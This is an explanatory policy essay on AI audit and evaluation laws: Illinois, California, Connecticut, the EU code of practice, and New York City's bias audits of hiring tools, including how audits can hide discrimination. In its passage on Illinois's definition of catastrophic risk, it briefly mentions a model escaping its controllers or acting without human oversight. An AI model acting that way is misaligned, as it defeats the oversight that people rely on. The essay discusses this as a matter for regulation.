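The act deals with some of the conflicts of interest that weaken outside evaluations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the act does not specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read them on site.

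The developer has to publish its redacted copy of the audit within 30 days. It may cut material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must generally explain the cuts. It may not cut a conclusion because it is unfavourable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that individuals cannot sue under the act.

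New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no equivalent of the Illinois audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the most significant departure from the New York and California laws on powerful models.

California's newer laws regulate evaluators instead of requiring evaluations. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire an IVO to develop or operate an AI system. Each IVO will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on which systems failed.

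An earlier version of SB 813 would have given companies much more protection in lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a draft under which a court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved organisation had certified the system that caused an injury. The injured person could have challenged the presumption, but would often have needed records that only the developer held. In the law as passed, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a company can still use a good audit in its defence.

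From January 2029, AB 1405, passed alongside SB 813, bars unregistered people from selling or conducting certain AI audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait 12 months before working for a company they had audited. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, although a broader rule forbids audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would be expected to impair their independence.

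Connecticut's pilot scheme can approve up to five organisations to verify AI systems. The Connecticut General Assembly (2026) first drafted the pilot to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, and HB 5222 replaced that draft with substantially similar provisions. The scheme could therefore cover social harms, but only in companies that volunteer. Fathom, which promotes the independent verification organisation model, quotes the scholar Gillian Hadfield as saying that companies "opt for the benefits of being verified", but a company that expects to fail has little reason to take part.

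The code of practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in another way. Signatories undertake to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The code makes exceptions, for instance when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The risks that signatories must always assess include harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code therefore comes closer to covering social harms than the Illinois act does, but a model giving a wrong polling date would rarely count as a systemic risk.

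None of these schemes requires the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few leading companies.

### The gap for social harms

Of the enacted American measures that Kalkar and colleagues list, only the Illinois act requires developers to undergo an outside assessment, and it covers only catastrophic risks. The two federal proposals on their list also focus on catastrophic risks. So does a draft bill from Anthropic, which would let the government act on an evaluation only if it found an imminent risk of a catastrophe.

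The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois act excludes even very serious social harms. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its controllers.100 suicides to which a chatbot contributed in separate conversations would almost certainly fall outside the definition.

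There are some good reasons to treat catastrophic risks differently from social harms. Nobody can compensate the victims of a pandemic, and only a few companies train the most powerful models, so rules for those models affect few businesses. Existing laws on negligence, discrimination, privacy and misleading products already cover many social harms. But those laws mostly depend on someone noticing the harm. A job applicant may never learn that a tool marked them down, and a voter who misses a deadline may not realise that a chatbot gave them the wrong date. Routine tests can find such faults even if no victim comes forward.

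The rules for companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, come closer to filling the gap. Connecticut's SB 5 requires their operators to detect and respond to expressions of self-harm and to prevent replies that encourage harm, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar protocol and lets people injured by a violation sue. An independent evaluation suite such as VERA-MH could show whether an operator's protocol works. If a chatbot repeatedly ignored clear statements of suicidal intent, a regulator would have evidence that the operator was breaking a specific duty, without having to argue about what a good chatbot should do in general.

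Some laws on online services require outside audits for social harms. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) names the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's law on the design of services used by children. Under the EU act, the largest platforms pay for yearly audits that cover, among other duties, how they deal with risks to elections and children. A chatbot is subject to these audits only if it meets the act's definition of a covered service.

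### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory AI audits for a social harm. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144, passed in 2021, as the first law of its kind in the United States. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

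The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws may forbid it. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

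In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law lets employers judge whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer whose recruiters consider the tool's score alongside other information can conclude that it has no duty to publish a report. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing report does not show whether the employer obeyed the law.

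Employers also had reasons not to publish bad results. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, whereas the fine for a first violation was at most $500. Almost all the published reports had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law did not apply to them.

Employers could have faced fines of up to $1,500 a day for repeated violations, or more than $500,000 a year, but they had little reason to expect them. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. A complaint-based system was unlikely to work well because candidates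 cannot complain about a tool they do not know an employer is using.

A Stanford study described in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) showed that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. This can happen when an audit averages results across jobs. For example, a hypothetical tool might treat two groups equally for warehouse jobs but not for analyst jobs, and the average could hide the difference.

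| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 400 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst | 180 of 600 (30%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Both | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 0.95 |

An audit that reported only the combined figures would show almost no difference between Black and white applicants, even though Black applicants were half as likely to be selected for analyst jobs.

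The Center for Democracy and Technology describes the New York law as apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The law could have worked better if the city had kept a register of every employer using a scoring tool, whether or not a human also looked at the score. Each employer would then have had to file an audit or explain why it was exempt, and the city could have checked a random sample. Fixing the averaging problem would also have required auditors to report results by type of job.

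### Objections to official schemes

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessment may protect companies more than people. This concern applies most clearly when passing an audit gives a company legal protection. A company could pay for a narrow audit, pass it, and use the certificate to defend itself against someone harmed by a fault the audit didn't cover. Supporters reply that companies need some reward for volunteering. California's final compromise is reasonable because it lets the company present its audit and the injured person show what the audit left out. A state could also offer rewards that don't weaken victims' claims, such as an advantage in bidding for government contracts.

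Licensing can also limit who does evaluations. When AB 1405 was still a scheme for enrolling auditors, the state agency estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If 100 auditors covered that cost through fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large consultancy could afford this, but many charities could not. The enacted law also conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some requirements, which may help firms that already audit companies' finances.

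SB 813 requires working groups on standards that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult consumer, labour and civil society groups as appropriate, but the bill does not guarantee them a place in the working groups. Engineers know how the systems work, but they may favour standards that their employers already meet. Ohio's proposed voluntary licence offers some protection against this. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the state could revoke the licence if an evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

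Licensing makes most sense for audits with legal consequences. SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, so a charity that asks a public chatbot about polling dates is not conducting one. States should preserve that distinction, because requiring a licence for all testing would exclude many of the evaluators who find social harms while working without a developer's invitation.

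Some campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction object to independent evaluation altogether, arguing that it puts the burden of proof on the public. Companies can keep building and releasing systems until charities or public agencies, often working for free, show that a particular system is dangerous. An evaluation that finds no danger may reassure people even though most evaluators do not claim to certify a system as safe. The campaigners also argue that this work draws money and attention away from laws that would make companies prove safety first.

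When the law lets a company release a product without permission, the burden of showing that there is a problem falls on others, whether or not independent evaluators exist. Since 1938, American drug companies have had to show that new medicines are safe before selling them, and since 1962 that they work, so regulators needed ways to test those claims. A future law that required developers to prove their chatbots safe would need reliable tests too. Campaigners who object to independent evaluation have a stronger case when a government offers voluntary evaluation as a substitute for regulation, because a company can then refuse the test and carry on selling.

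For many social harms, it may be fairest to divide the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would have to produce the evidence that only it can supply, such as usage figures and failure rates on real conversations. The regulator would then have to show that the harm was serious enough to justify a fine or a restriction. If the developer withheld the evidence, the regulator could assume it was unfavourable. This would remove the advantage a developer now has when outsiders cannot measure a problem.

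Business groups worry about the cost to small firms. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York City's council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a new package of AI bills defined "chatbot" and other terms so broadly that they could cover routine business software. An evaluation suite covering one harm in one language has an illustrative cost of $174,750, which a shop that uses a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours could not pay. But if the chatbot's supplier paid for the evaluation and had 1,000 customers, the cost would be about $175 per customer.

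The supplier's test would not cover every customer's setup of the chatbot, so some customers would still need their own tests. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that lawmakers decide which systems need independent evaluation by considering factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and whether they can challenge the decision. A model might need independent evaluation when it is used to screen job applicants, but would not when it is used to draft emails.

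Tomkowitz also objected that several of the New York bills would make businesses comply with standards that did not yet exist. That is a sound objection to penalties, but not to requiring companies to start testing. A city could require companies to publish their test results and methods for two years, then use those results to set a realistic pass mark.

Political pressure is harder to deal with, because governments disagree about what counts as harm. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group, the kind of discrimination an impact ratio can reveal. Three months later he ordered agencies to buy only language models that met the order's principles of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". A later president could reverse both orders, and an evaluator that relied on government contracts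 might have to change its rubric each time the policy changed.

An elected government can legitimately decide which harms to regulate, but it should not be able to change evaluation results. If evaluators publish their test cases and a separate rate for each behaviour, the public can see how often an AI screening tool rejected qualified applicants from each group, even after a new government stops enforcing a rule on discrimination. Some harms, such as giving voters the wrong election date, involve no real political disagreement because all parties can agree on the correct date.

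### Conditions for a scheme that works

The Center for Democracy and Technology's warnings imply that an effective scheme must examine the most important causes of risk, cover the harms that most affect people, and protect the public at least as well as it protects companies. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and hard to predict how people will use a system. A scheme therefore needs tests whose validity others can check, and a way to revise them. The Center's staff have also warned about a "monoculture" among evaluators, which is a reason to approve evaluators from different backgrounds.

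None of the schemes in the table clearly meets all of these conditions. The Illinois act requires audits, access to internal documents and published reports, but it does not cover social harms or require a test of the model. California's SB 813 could cover social harms, but no company has to take part and the public may never see the results. New York City required an audit and publication for a harm that affects ordinary people, but let employers decide whether the law applied to them and rarely checked.

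A legislature could combine the stronger parts of these laws without creating a new kind of institution. For example, it could require the largest chatbot companies to have an outside evaluator test their products every year for harms listed in the law, such as bad crisis advice and wrong voting information. It could adopt the Illinois rules on access and fees but have the regulator assign the evaluator. The evaluator would publish a failure rate for each behaviour, and the regulator would retest a random sample of products. As in California, a pass would be relevant but not conclusive evidence in court, so people harmed by a chatbot could still sue.
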